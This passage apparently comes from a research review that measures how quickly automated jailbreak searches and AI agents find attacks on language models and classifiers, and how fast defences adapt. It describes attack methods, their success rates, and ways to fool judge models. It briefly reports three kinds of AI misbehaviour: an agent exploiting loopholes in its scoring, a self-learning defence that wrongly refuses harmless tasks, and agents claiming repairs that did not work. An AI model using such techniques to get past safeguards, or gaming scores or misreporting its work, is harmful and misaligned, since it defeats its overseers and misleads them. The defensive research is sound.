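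The target matters as much as the method. PAIR needed about a hundred times as many queries on Llama-2 as on Vicuna-13B. Comparisons between rows are only approximate, because the studies used different requests and judges. For example, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was 48% in one study and 60% in another.

These figures are out of date because developers have replaced nearly all of the models tested. Mia and colleagues report that current models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably than the models on which researchers developed these attacks, but they find that automated attacks still get past strong safety training. Their experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

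Two studies from 2026 give newer figures for older methods, which they used as baselines. In one, the best of GCG's descendants got past an OpenAI safety classifier on 47.5% of requests. In the other, AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN that builds up a library of strategies, succeeded on about 30% of new tasks, with one try each, against AI agents running open-weight models from 2026. These older kinds of search therefore still work, at least on open models. Neither result shows how much effort PAIR or Best-of-N now takes against a flagship model protected by its developer's classifiers.

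### AI agents that invent attack methods

All the searches described so far change the prompt but keep the search method fixed. Inventing a better method is a separate task, and it determines how much attackers improve from one patch to the next (a). People used to invent these methods. For example, TAP appeared two months after PAIR and halved the number of queries per success in its designers' tests on GPT-4.

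In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write new attack algorithms. They gave agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 33 published white-box attacks and their scores. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it on a fixed computing budget and used the score to plan the next one. A run lasted about 100 rounds and needed no human intervention between them.

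One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm got 80% of these past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack. A separate run, whose agent couldn't see the other's work, reached 75%. Each attack was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations, which would take an A100 GPU about 15 minutes at its full rated speed and longer in practice.

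In another test, the agents worked on an artificial puzzle with three small models. The algorithms they wrote for it also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The best two algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

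Panfilov and colleagues report that most of the progress came from combining parts of published attacks and tuning them. New ideas were rare and mostly helped a stuck search start improving again. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG and internet access instead of the whole library, its lowest remaining error was about 18 times as large. Late in one run, after the agent stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began exploiting loopholes in the scoring, which lowered its reported error but didn't help on new queries.

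The authors attribute some of this to their set-up, in which an agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything, and they regard the results as a lower bound. But the two strongest agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea, which the authors think may be a local optimum (better than similar ideas, but not the best possible), so more rounds might not have brought more progress.

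Even recombination could matter to a developer. Raising the success rate from 47.5% to 80% gives an attacker 68% more successes with the same amount of computing. If attackers improved that much in every patch cycle, each patch would have to block about 41% of the jailbreaks they would otherwise find to keep the rate constant. This is a pessimistic reading of one experiment, because the agents may have found easy improvements that nobody had tried to make, and the algorithms need the target's weights, which developers of hosted classifiers keep private. But Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, so an attacker could run this kind of research without any AI company monitoring it.

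### Searching for reasons instead of prompts

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, had AI agents look for reusable explanations of why attacks succeed. Before writing an attack, their system states a hypothesis about a weakness and the evidence that would refute it. It then runs the attack and checks whether the target's behaviour fits the explanation. One explanation is that an agent may judge each step of a task separately and miss the harm the steps do together. The system keeps an explanation, or "concept", only after several confirmations.

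The targets were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running on three open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. Some attacks came from the user and others from instructions planted in files or web pages, so not all are jailbreaks in the usual sense. After the search, each method had one try at each new case, with no feedback.

The new system succeeded on 47.0% of these cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival searches. It used 594 attempts during the search with Claude Code and 634 with Codex, about 30% fewer than the strongest rival, which used 826 and 917. The other rivals used more, up to 3,365 and 3,239 for AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the weaker ones. In some individual settings, a rival needed fewer attempts than the new system.

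Two other results in the same study reduce the gap further. The benchmark creators' published attacks succeeded on about 37% of cases without any search, more than any of the five rivals. The new system also used stronger AI models for its research than most of its rivals. When Mao and colleagues ran it on the same model as four of the rivals, against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, it tied with the best of the four on one benchmark and led by one point on another and almost 11 on the third.

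The study is still useful as a measure of speed, because it counts distinct weaknesses as well as successful prompts. Across 1,228 attempts, the system confirmed 117 concepts, or about one for every ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, so a new concept took less than two hours of running the target on average, not counting the time the researcher agents spent thinking. But many of these concepts are closely related. They fall into eight families, and the largest, in which an attacker falsely claims to have permission, appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. An automated attack can therefore find many concepts quickly by exploiting a small number of underlying weaknesses.

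The experiment also suggests that success during a search poorly predicts what the attacker can reuse. In one setting, removing the component that audits the concepts lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered success on new cases by almost 18 percentage points.

### Transfer to other models and survival after an update

Transfer, in which a jailbreak found on one model works on another, would let an attacker run the slow part of a search in private. It would also mean that a jailbreak could still be used after the model it was found on is retired.

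In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on small open models, and the suffixes transferred surprisingly well to commercial ones. When a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 48% on Claude 1, but only 2% on Claude 2. They suspected that GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Optimising for longer could make transfer worse, since the suffix became too specialised to the models used in the search. An attacker who can't test on the real target therefore has no easy way to tell when to stop optimising.

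PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 also worked 65% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 44% of the time on Google's Gemini Pro. They worked at most 2% of the time on Llama-2 and the two Claude models, which were also hard to attack directly.

The two studies tested different versions of the same OpenAI models, so comparing them gives a hint about the effect of updates. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI and other developers before publishing. Their suffixes, generated only on Vicuna, had a success rate of about 34% on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Chao and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna again and had a success rate of 4% on the January 2024 version. On GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 34% to 57%. The studies used different suffixes, requests and judges, so the updates may not explain all of the change. These results give no evidence that a new version reliably stops an old family of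 attacks.

Explanatory concepts may transfer better than prompts. When Mao and colleagues used concepts found on one model against another, they achieved on average 88% of the success of the second model's own concepts. Results varied widely between models. Concepts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 87% of cases with MiniMax-M2.7, more than that model's own concepts did, while concepts from MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded on 43% with Kimi K2.6, compared with 71% for Kimi K2.6's own. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered success by 6 to 9 percentage points. Some concepts transferred poorly between kinds of task, with one benchmark's concepts succeeding on only 8% of another's cases.

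Mao and colleagues also wrote one fix for each family of weaknesses (for example, checking for real authorisation before a privileged action) and ran the same attacks again. The combined fixes lowered success on one benchmark from about 76% to 35%. This is encouraging for patching weaknesses in bulk, but about a third of the attacks still worked even though nobody had adapted them to the fixes. The next section covers how defences hold up when attackers do adapt.

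### Why laboratory speeds don't carry over directly

Most of these experiments tested models without a separate classifier and without anyone who might close the attacker's account. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that someone intent on misuse would do the same. An attacker on a closely monitored service may therefore never match the time calculated by multiplying the laboratory's seconds per query by its number of queries.

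Automated judges sometimes count harmless replies as jailbreaks and sometimes miss real ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no common refusal phrase from a set list, so a useless or rambling reply could count as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 examples. A refusal-phrase rule wrongly counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, the judge they chose for PAIR, made that mistake on only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR may therefore have been faster than its published figures, since it would often have kept searching after it had succeeded.

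The test requests are often easier than those that companies guard most closely. The standard test sets include requests such as writing a phishing email, and Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete. These tests also mostly measure one answer at a time. If a harmful project needs answers to 20 questions and an attack has a 90% chance of working on each, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 20 is about 12%. For an attack that works 48% of the time, it is less than one in a million. Real successes aren't independent, and an attacker can switch methods when one fails, but a high success rate on single requests still falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

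Most of these studies make attackers look slower than they are because they test one method at a time, while a real attacker can combine several. When Hughes and colleagues added another known technique to Best-of-N, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. A little human help can also make an automated attack much more successful. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

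## Laboratory measurements of how well defences adapt

Measuring patch coverage requires updating a defence partway through a study and then attacking it again. Few laboratory studies do this, and fewer let the attacker respond to the update. Results range from an update that stopped 94% of unseen variants to code repairs that almost never survived the next attack. Much of that gap depends on whether the attacker or the defender acted last.

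### Learning from one example of each jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Rapid Response*. Earlier defences were meant to provide broad resistance to jailbreaks, but attackers had publicly broken some of them within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers instead watch for successful jailbreaks and use a handful of examples to block the whole class of similar attacks.

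Their benchmark uses six published black-box strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, and a method that steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. The researchers ran every strategy on three sets of 100 harmful requests. The defence learned from examples in the first set. The second set used the same strategies on new requests, and the third used variants that the defence had never seen, such as a different cipher, to simulate an attacker who alters a jailbreak after a patch. To check for false positives, the researchers also sent harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that checked the user's message before it reached the model.

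One example is not enough to train a classifier, so the researchers used it to generate more, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy and wrote a new prompt applying it to that request. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, six observed jailbreaks became about 6,000 training examples. Many of the generated prompts were poor, and some contained a much milder request than the intended one.

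Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these examples:

- **Guard fine-tuning** retrains the classifier on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Regex** has a language model write text patterns that match the jailbreaks and then blocks any message that fits one.
- **Embedding** converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trains a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
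- **Guard few-shot** leaves the classifier as it is but shows it the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a message.
- **Defense prompt** adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's message.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the three models. Regex cut the rate more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, also after one example of each, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants, as one would expect of a method that matches wording.

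Most of the benefit came from the copies. Without them, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both test sets, and with 1,000 attempts per strategy it let through about 1.3%. Using the strongest copying model instead of the weakest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, though results didn't improve steadily across the models in between. A developer can therefore cover more attacks by using more computing power, without waiting for more jailbreaks to be found.

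Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. The researchers had set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was. They caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the classifier to WildChat messages. A developer whose users write differently might see more false positives.

The 93.6% figure is the best published evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. But the classifier had seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the figure measures coverage only within known families. If half of attackers' future jailbreaks used strategies the developer had never seen, and the patch did nothing against those, its overall coverage would be about 47%. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, so nobody searched for a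 way past the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the developer responds to jailbreaks might design new ones to get around that response.

Equally important for real patching, the benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the reply has gone out. This is reasonable up to a point, since the review can be slower and more careful when no user is waiting. But if the review misses a jailbreak, the developer has no example from which to generate similar ones, and that jailbreak keeps working however fast the rest of the system is. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges. If a single reply could cause serious harm, a patch made afterwards comes too late.

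### How fixed attack sets flatter a defence

Researchers usually test their defences on a fixed list of attack prompts, or on a weak search that wasn't designed to target the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that such tests can't establish robustness. A defence may pass them by recognising features of the listed attacks that an attacker could easily change.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks used gradient calculations, random search, human-guided exploration, and reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves by receiving rewards for success. They got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences' developers had originally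 reported attack success rates near zero.

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes attackers who put considerable resources into tuning their attacks. Its success rates therefore show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they don't measure how long each defence would hold against someone with $100 or a single afternoon. The defences also stayed the same throughout, which gave the attacker the last move, whereas *Rapid Response* gives it to the defender. Each side looks strong when it moves last, but on a deployed system both sides can keep responding to each other.

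A guard that blocks many prepared attacks can be almost useless against an attack that adapts to it. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) put Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. On prepared adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the guard cut the attack success rate from 26% to 8%. The researchers then ran AutoDAN-Turbo, the strategy-collecting search from the previous section, which refined its prompts using the guarded model's replies. It succeeded on 98% of requests without the guard and 97.9% with it.

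Another adaptive attack, X-Teaming, works over several turns of conversation. It succeeded on 50% of requests without a defence and 39.9% with Llama Guard 3. SafeHarbor, a guard that looks up safety rules in a stored memory of risks, lowered the success rate to 35.2%. Le and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attacker still compromises a static guard in about one episode in three. Their other attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, was stronger and beat the same two guards 93% to 98% of the time.

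### A defence that turns failures into rules

Le and colleagues designed Self-Evolving Defense (SED) to keep learning while attackers probe it. After each episode, a judge model reads the whole exchange, including any tools the agent used. If the agent did something harmful, a language model writes a short rule describing what to look for and how to respond. The system files related rules under a more general one, which may also catch variants that the specific rules don't cover. Before the next task, it picks the three most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

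The model's weights never change, so a new rule can take effect in the next episode. This makes patch latency as short as it could reasonably be, but a judge has to review every episode. In one run on coding tasks, the judge reviewed 1,424 episodes and found 96 harmful ones, which the system used to produce 23 rules.

With SED in place, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 98% to 17.8%, and X-Teaming's fell from 50% to 7.8%. Even SED did better against the fixed HarmBench prompts, of which only 3.1% succeeded. In one sequence of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, in a median of 3 rounds. Against SED it succeeded on 10, in a median of 11.5 rounds, and the earliest successes came while SED's library of rules was still empty. The library built from HarmBench needed only 12 rules, drawn from 17 harmful episodes.

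SED helped most when the model it protected was easiest to jailbreak, and its advantage over static guards was much smaller on two stronger models. On GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 10.1% of the time against SafeHarbor and 8.5% against SED. On Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 12.2% of the time against SafeHarbor and 10.4% against SED.

Le and colleagues also tested the system as they added its parts one at a time. When the agent could only recall similar past attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 42% of requests. Turning those attacks into rules lowered this to 28%, and grouping the rules under general ones lowered it to 18%. The defence used the same kind of experience each time, so the improvement came from generalising it better. A developer who only adds each reported prompt to a blocklist would miss most of that improvement.

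Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring the coverage of a single patch. The researchers ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 and stopped updating the library after the first 100 requests. Over the whole sequence, 23.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with a library that was continually updated. The updates from the first 100 requests therefore prevented 43% of the successful attacks, and continued updates raised this to 60%. Both figures include the period when the library was still filling, so they probably understate how well the rules worked once in place.

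The attackers in these tests, both search programs, could respond to each update by refining their prompts against the current rules. However, they had a fixed number of queries per request, and nobody redesigned them to exploit SED in particular. An attacker who knew the system might target the judge, which in these experiments was the same model as the agent it judged. A jailbreak that also misled the judge would produce no rule. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted false experiences in the memories of self-improving agents.

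SED also made the agent somewhat more cautious on harmless tasks. On those from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step misuse, a frozen library of 14 rules lowered the average score from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised wrongful refusals from 0% to 5.1%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the library kept learning during the tasks. Some tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that would be harmful on its own, and the judge misclassified these as attacks. The system then wrote rules that blocked similar harmless tasks. A defence that learns without human review can therefore add false positives even when nobody is attacking it.

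### Rules that fix known cases

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable idea against prompt injection. The system starts with a library of 24 defences. When an attack gets past them, a language model proposes new detection rules, and a checking program accepts a rule only if it catches every example of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless samples.

The researchers wrote 200 new attacks in nine families and ran them against three agents. Every defence that didn't learn, including CAITLYN's starting library, let through between 72.5% and 80% of the attacks. CAITLYN then learned from the attacks it had missed in one half of the set and kept four new rules. Success across all 200 attacks fell to about 39% on each agent, roughly half the earlier rate.

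The results behind that average were almost all-or-nothing. In three families, success dropped to zero or close to it. In four others, between 83% and 100% of attacks still worked. The remaining two families had never worked on any of the three agents, with or without a defence. The half of attacks that the update stopped included some that the system had learned from.

Liang and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the system learned from one family at a time and was then tested on 100 unseen cases. It detected 30 of them, up from 16 before learning, and the false positive rate stayed at 1.6%. It therefore caught 14 of the 84 cases it would otherwise have missed, a coverage of 17%. Ten of those 14 belonged to a family that had failed against all three agents even without a defence, so the practical gain was smaller still. When the researchers gave the system all its misses at once, it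 produced no acceptable rule, because no single rule could match such varied cases.

They also gave an attacking model the four rules from the first experiment and up to five tries at rewriting each of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked. After each try, the only feedback was whether the new version got through. In 50 cases, the rules matched text that the attacker couldn't change without giving up the attack's target. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got past the rules. The researchers then fed these 38 back into CAITLYN. One update was enough to detect them all, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

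The checking program rejects any rule that misses an example, so the system could hardly have produced an update without a perfect score. The attacker didn't get another turn, and the result doesn't measure whether the update would catch a 39th rewrite. It does show that the system could repair known failures without a person writing the rule, which shortens patch latency.

The rise in false positives, which Liang and colleagues call minimal, deserves more attention. If every later round added the same 1.6 percentage points, ten more rounds would bring the rate to 18%. Real rounds might add less, or later rules might replace earlier ones, but a defender who answers each mutation with another narrow rule can reach the highest false-positive rate they can tolerate while the attacker still has mutations to try.

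Automatic patching also has speed limits. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes no more than ten attempts a day, because an attacker could otherwise flood it with new attacks to run up its costs. In the main experiment, 59 of 77 attempts produced no accepted rule, and most of the rules that passed the checker were later removed for being too broad. A new rule without a concrete example of the attack behind it must also go through a trial period, when it monitors traffic but blocks nothing.

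### What happens when the attacker can read the fix

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026), a study of software repair, gave attackers the most freedom to respond. It set AI agents against each other in five software environments with flaws that had no published fix. The attacking agent could read the defender's code changes, and both agents carried what they had learned from one round to the next. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

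The score overstates how often an attacker got around a working repair, because the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or no longer did its job. The researchers reviewed only five of the defender-first rounds in detail. The 117 rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials. In one reviewed round, the defender clearly failed to adapt. Its change stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the change and a later attack succeeded.

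Other results from the same study look better for defenders. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals between software changes in which the original exploit had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). An agent running GPT-5.5 successfully repaired 178 of 209 publicly known memory flaws, although each repair only had to stop the observable effects of the known exploit. Stopping a reported attack is evidently much easier than writing a repair that holds up against an attacker who studies it.

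Jailbreak patching may be less one-sided than this, for several reasons. The developer of a hosted model can keep a new classifier private, so an attacker has to infer its limits from which messages it blocks. A retrained classifier usually blocks more related attacks than a code repair does. Developers also knowingly accept some false positives from a classifier, whereas Heldt and colleagues counted a repair as a loss if it broke legitimate functions. Under an equally strict rule, CAITLYN's last update might have counted as a loss.

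A programmer can sometimes remove a flaw in code completely and test that the program handles every relevant input correctly. But a classifier only estimates whether a message is harmful, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until the estimate is wrong.

In the study's five non-public environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but 9 of those repairs did not earn full marks. A developer who let a model write patches would need to test separately whether they worked.

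### Coverage figures side by side

The table gives the main results in terms of coverage, as far as the experiments allow. The percentages for Le and colleagues and Liang and colleagues come from their published success and detection rates.

| Study | What the test counted | Share stopped | How the attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Unseen variants of known strategies | 94% | Not at all |
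| Le and colleagues, frozen library | Successful attacks on GLM-5.2 | 43% | By refining prompts against fixed rules |
| Le and colleagues, learning library | Successful attacks on GLM-5.2 | 60% | By refining prompts as the rules changed |
| Liang and colleagues, new cases | Unseen injections that the old library missed | 17% | Not at all |
| Liang and colleagues, rewritten attacks | The same 38 attacks used for the update | 100% | Not after the update |
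| Heldt and colleagues | Rounds in which the defender changed the code | 2% | By reading the repair and attacking again |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks, models and measures all differ. They do suggest caution about high coverage figures, since the 94% and the 100% both come from tests in which the attacker didn't get another turn. A low figure can have causes other than an adaptive attacker. CAITLYN's 17% came from a fixed set of attacks and reflects rules that were too narrow.

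A patch would need coverage above about 41% to offset attackers' progress under the pessimistic estimate drawn from *Claudini*. The frozen library would barely exceed that threshold, and CAITLYN's rules would fall short. This comparison is rough because the frozen library learned from a hundred requests, and a real patch may draw on more or fewer.

### Defenders' own automated searches

Every update described so far began with an attack that had already succeeded. Developers can also attack their own systems first, as Vassilev recommends, and train on whatever their automated searches find, a practice called automated red-teaming. *DARWIN*'s guard model learns this way.

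Peng and colleagues distinguish red-teaming, which looks for new and varied jailbreaks, from their own proliferation method, which makes more examples of a known one. The two methods improve different parts of coverage, and Peng and colleagues suggest combining them. A developer could search for an unfamiliar strategy, generate a thousand variants of each success and retrain the classifier on all of them before release. SED allows something similar without retraining, because a developer can fill its library in advance with rules drawn from simulated attacks.

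Defenders have advantages in this search. A developer has the weights of its own model and classifiers, so it can run white-box attacks such as those in *Claudini*, which outsiders can't run on a hosted system. It also faces no rate limits or account bans, so it can make far more attempts than an attacker could make unnoticed.

The value of these advantages depends on whether the developer's search finds the jailbreaks that attackers would have found. The two strongest agents in *Claudini* arrived at the same idea independently, which gives some reason for optimism. If attackers and defenders search with similar AI models, they may often find similar jailbreaks, and the side that searches first gains most. But this overlap would not cover an attacker with an unusual idea. *The Attacker Moves Second* still used human attackers alongside three kinds of automatic search.

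The quality of the training examples also limits how well defences adapt. Models with safety training resist writing jailbreaks, and Peng and colleagues had to work around refusals from the model they used to copy jailbreaks. Some of the copies no longer contained the harmful request. If a developer labels such a copy as a jailbreak, the classifier learns to block nearly harmless text. Automated judges also make mistakes, which add failed attacks to the training data and keep some real jailbreaks out.

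More examples don't guarantee a broader patch. CAITLYN failed when it had to cover all the attacks it had missed with one set of rules, but it had some success when the same attacks were sorted by family. A retrained classifier can handle much more variety than a few written rules, but it still has to distinguish harmful messages from similar harmless ones. As the training set includes more attacks that resemble ordinary users' messages, covering each new family produces more false positives.

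A defence can end up stopping only the search programs it was trained against. A developer can check for this by leaving one program out of training, then running it on the finished defence with the same resources as before. If that program still finds jailbreaks just as quickly, the training protects against little beyond the methods the other programs use.

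## Timed and priced tests of deployed safeguards

Laboratory studies mostly attack a bare model. Tests of deployed systems better indicate λ, the rate at which real attackers could find jailbreaks, because the attacker must get past the classifiers and safety training together. Most public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and from FAR.AI. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, while FAR.AI estimates what an automated search would cost. On OpenAI's recent models, AISI found universal jailbreaks within hours, but FAR.AI found none.

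### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models under these jailbreaks gave forbidden information almost as accurately as they would have without safeguards. The attackers were AISI specialists, who work with the companies they test. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of that team, includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers as examples. In both cases, AISI reported its attacks and helped the company fix the vulnerabilities.

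AISI tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models, which it doesn't name, released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to succeed with the earlier model and more than 7 hours with the later one, about 40 times as long.

The two times measure somewhat different work. The expert only had to find and apply an already public attack to break the earlier model, but had to invent a new one for the later model. If someone had published the new attack, the next person might have needed only minutes again, until the developer patched it. The 40-fold rise is progress, but it depends partly on the new attack staying private.

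AISI credits the progress to better safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Gains in model capability seem to have contributed little. AISI ran a public attack competition with Gray Swan AI, a security company, and compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore can't rely on a more capable model being harder to jailbreak.

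Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did, and a single timing could easily have been much shorter or longer. AISI also warns that a model may comply but give an answer that is inaccurate or that a novice couldn't use.

### Differences between subjects and developers

Protection varies greatly even within one model. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Some classifiers cover a single subject, which leaves other subjects to the model's own refusals. A subject with few legitimate uses is easier to guard, because the developer can block more of it without many false positives. Even within a guarded subject, AISI found some harmful requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

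Jailbreak times also vary between developers. Of the latest models AISI had tested by late 2025, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much each company had spent on its defences and which models it chose to protect. The published summary of Davies's talk describes models with public weights as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

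Each combination of model and subject has its own λ. The strength of a model's biology classifier makes no difference to a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack. But many attackers don't care which company's model they use. If two models are about equally capable, they will choose the one that takes 30 minutes to jailbreak, and the other developer's extra work protects the public only from people who can't use the less protected model.

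### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, on many more people. It first recruited 183 people to try to get ten forbidden answers out of Claude 3.5. They spent about 3,000 hours over two months, with $15,000 in prize money on offer, and nobody got past all the safeguards. However, The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that this early version blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. An improved version wrongly blocked only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

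Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels to beat. One participant beat all eight within six days. By then participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages. Jan Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, noted at the time that nobody had found a single jailbreak that worked on every level. AISI later reported that those 3,700 hours produced one fully successful attack.

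At one find every 7 hours, 3,700 hours of work would have produced more than 500 universal jailbreaks. The two tests may have used different systems and different standards of success, but the difference in the attackers' skill probably explains much of the gap. AISI's testers were specialists with years of experience in this work, while the challenge was open to anyone. Many volunteers presumably tried the same few ideas, so much of their time went into repeating each other's work.

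Only a year later, a program did what almost all of the volunteers couldn't. The result is now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has replaced those classifiers.

According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), a fully automated search found universal jailbreaks of two deployed classifiers. Breaking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about $330 and 660,000 queries, and breaking OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about $210 and 800,000 queries. The search took months to develop, and AISI ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans. The companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts that sent so many blocked messages.

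Those prices therefore cover only running a finished program. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the work, even with AISI's help. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both have since developed countermeasures, so the prices may not apply to today's defences.

### FAR.AI's price list

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's mid-July 2026 test of how cheaply someone could break four flagship models with techniques that are already public. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These allow more than 100 million valid combinations. On each model, the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-built ones, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear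 and explosive weapons.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost per find by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The most expensive models cost at least 240 times as much to break as the cheapest. The cost also depends on the subject, and breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone cost about $24. These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

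Experts found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search did. About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the experts' combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from one in 56 to almost half. The experts exploited the same kind of weakness as the random search and did best on the same models and subjects. Their success rate was higher mainly because they concentrated on a few effective building blocks and left out those that did little or made an attack worse. An attacker who learns which blocks work could therefore raise λ by a factor of ten or more without inventing anything new.

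Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they found because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. The rewritten versions still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that any patches to these models covered particular prompts better than the techniques behind them, although the researchers didn't test the original prompts for comparison.

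A new version of a model can also resist jailbreaks better in some subjects and worse in others. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the experts found about as many or more on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

For the two strongest models, the price is a statistical lower bound. The 1,000 random tries found no universal jailbreaks, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the sample was representative, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The experts also failed in 500 further tries, which makes a number that high less likely because their combinations did much better than random ones on the weaker models.

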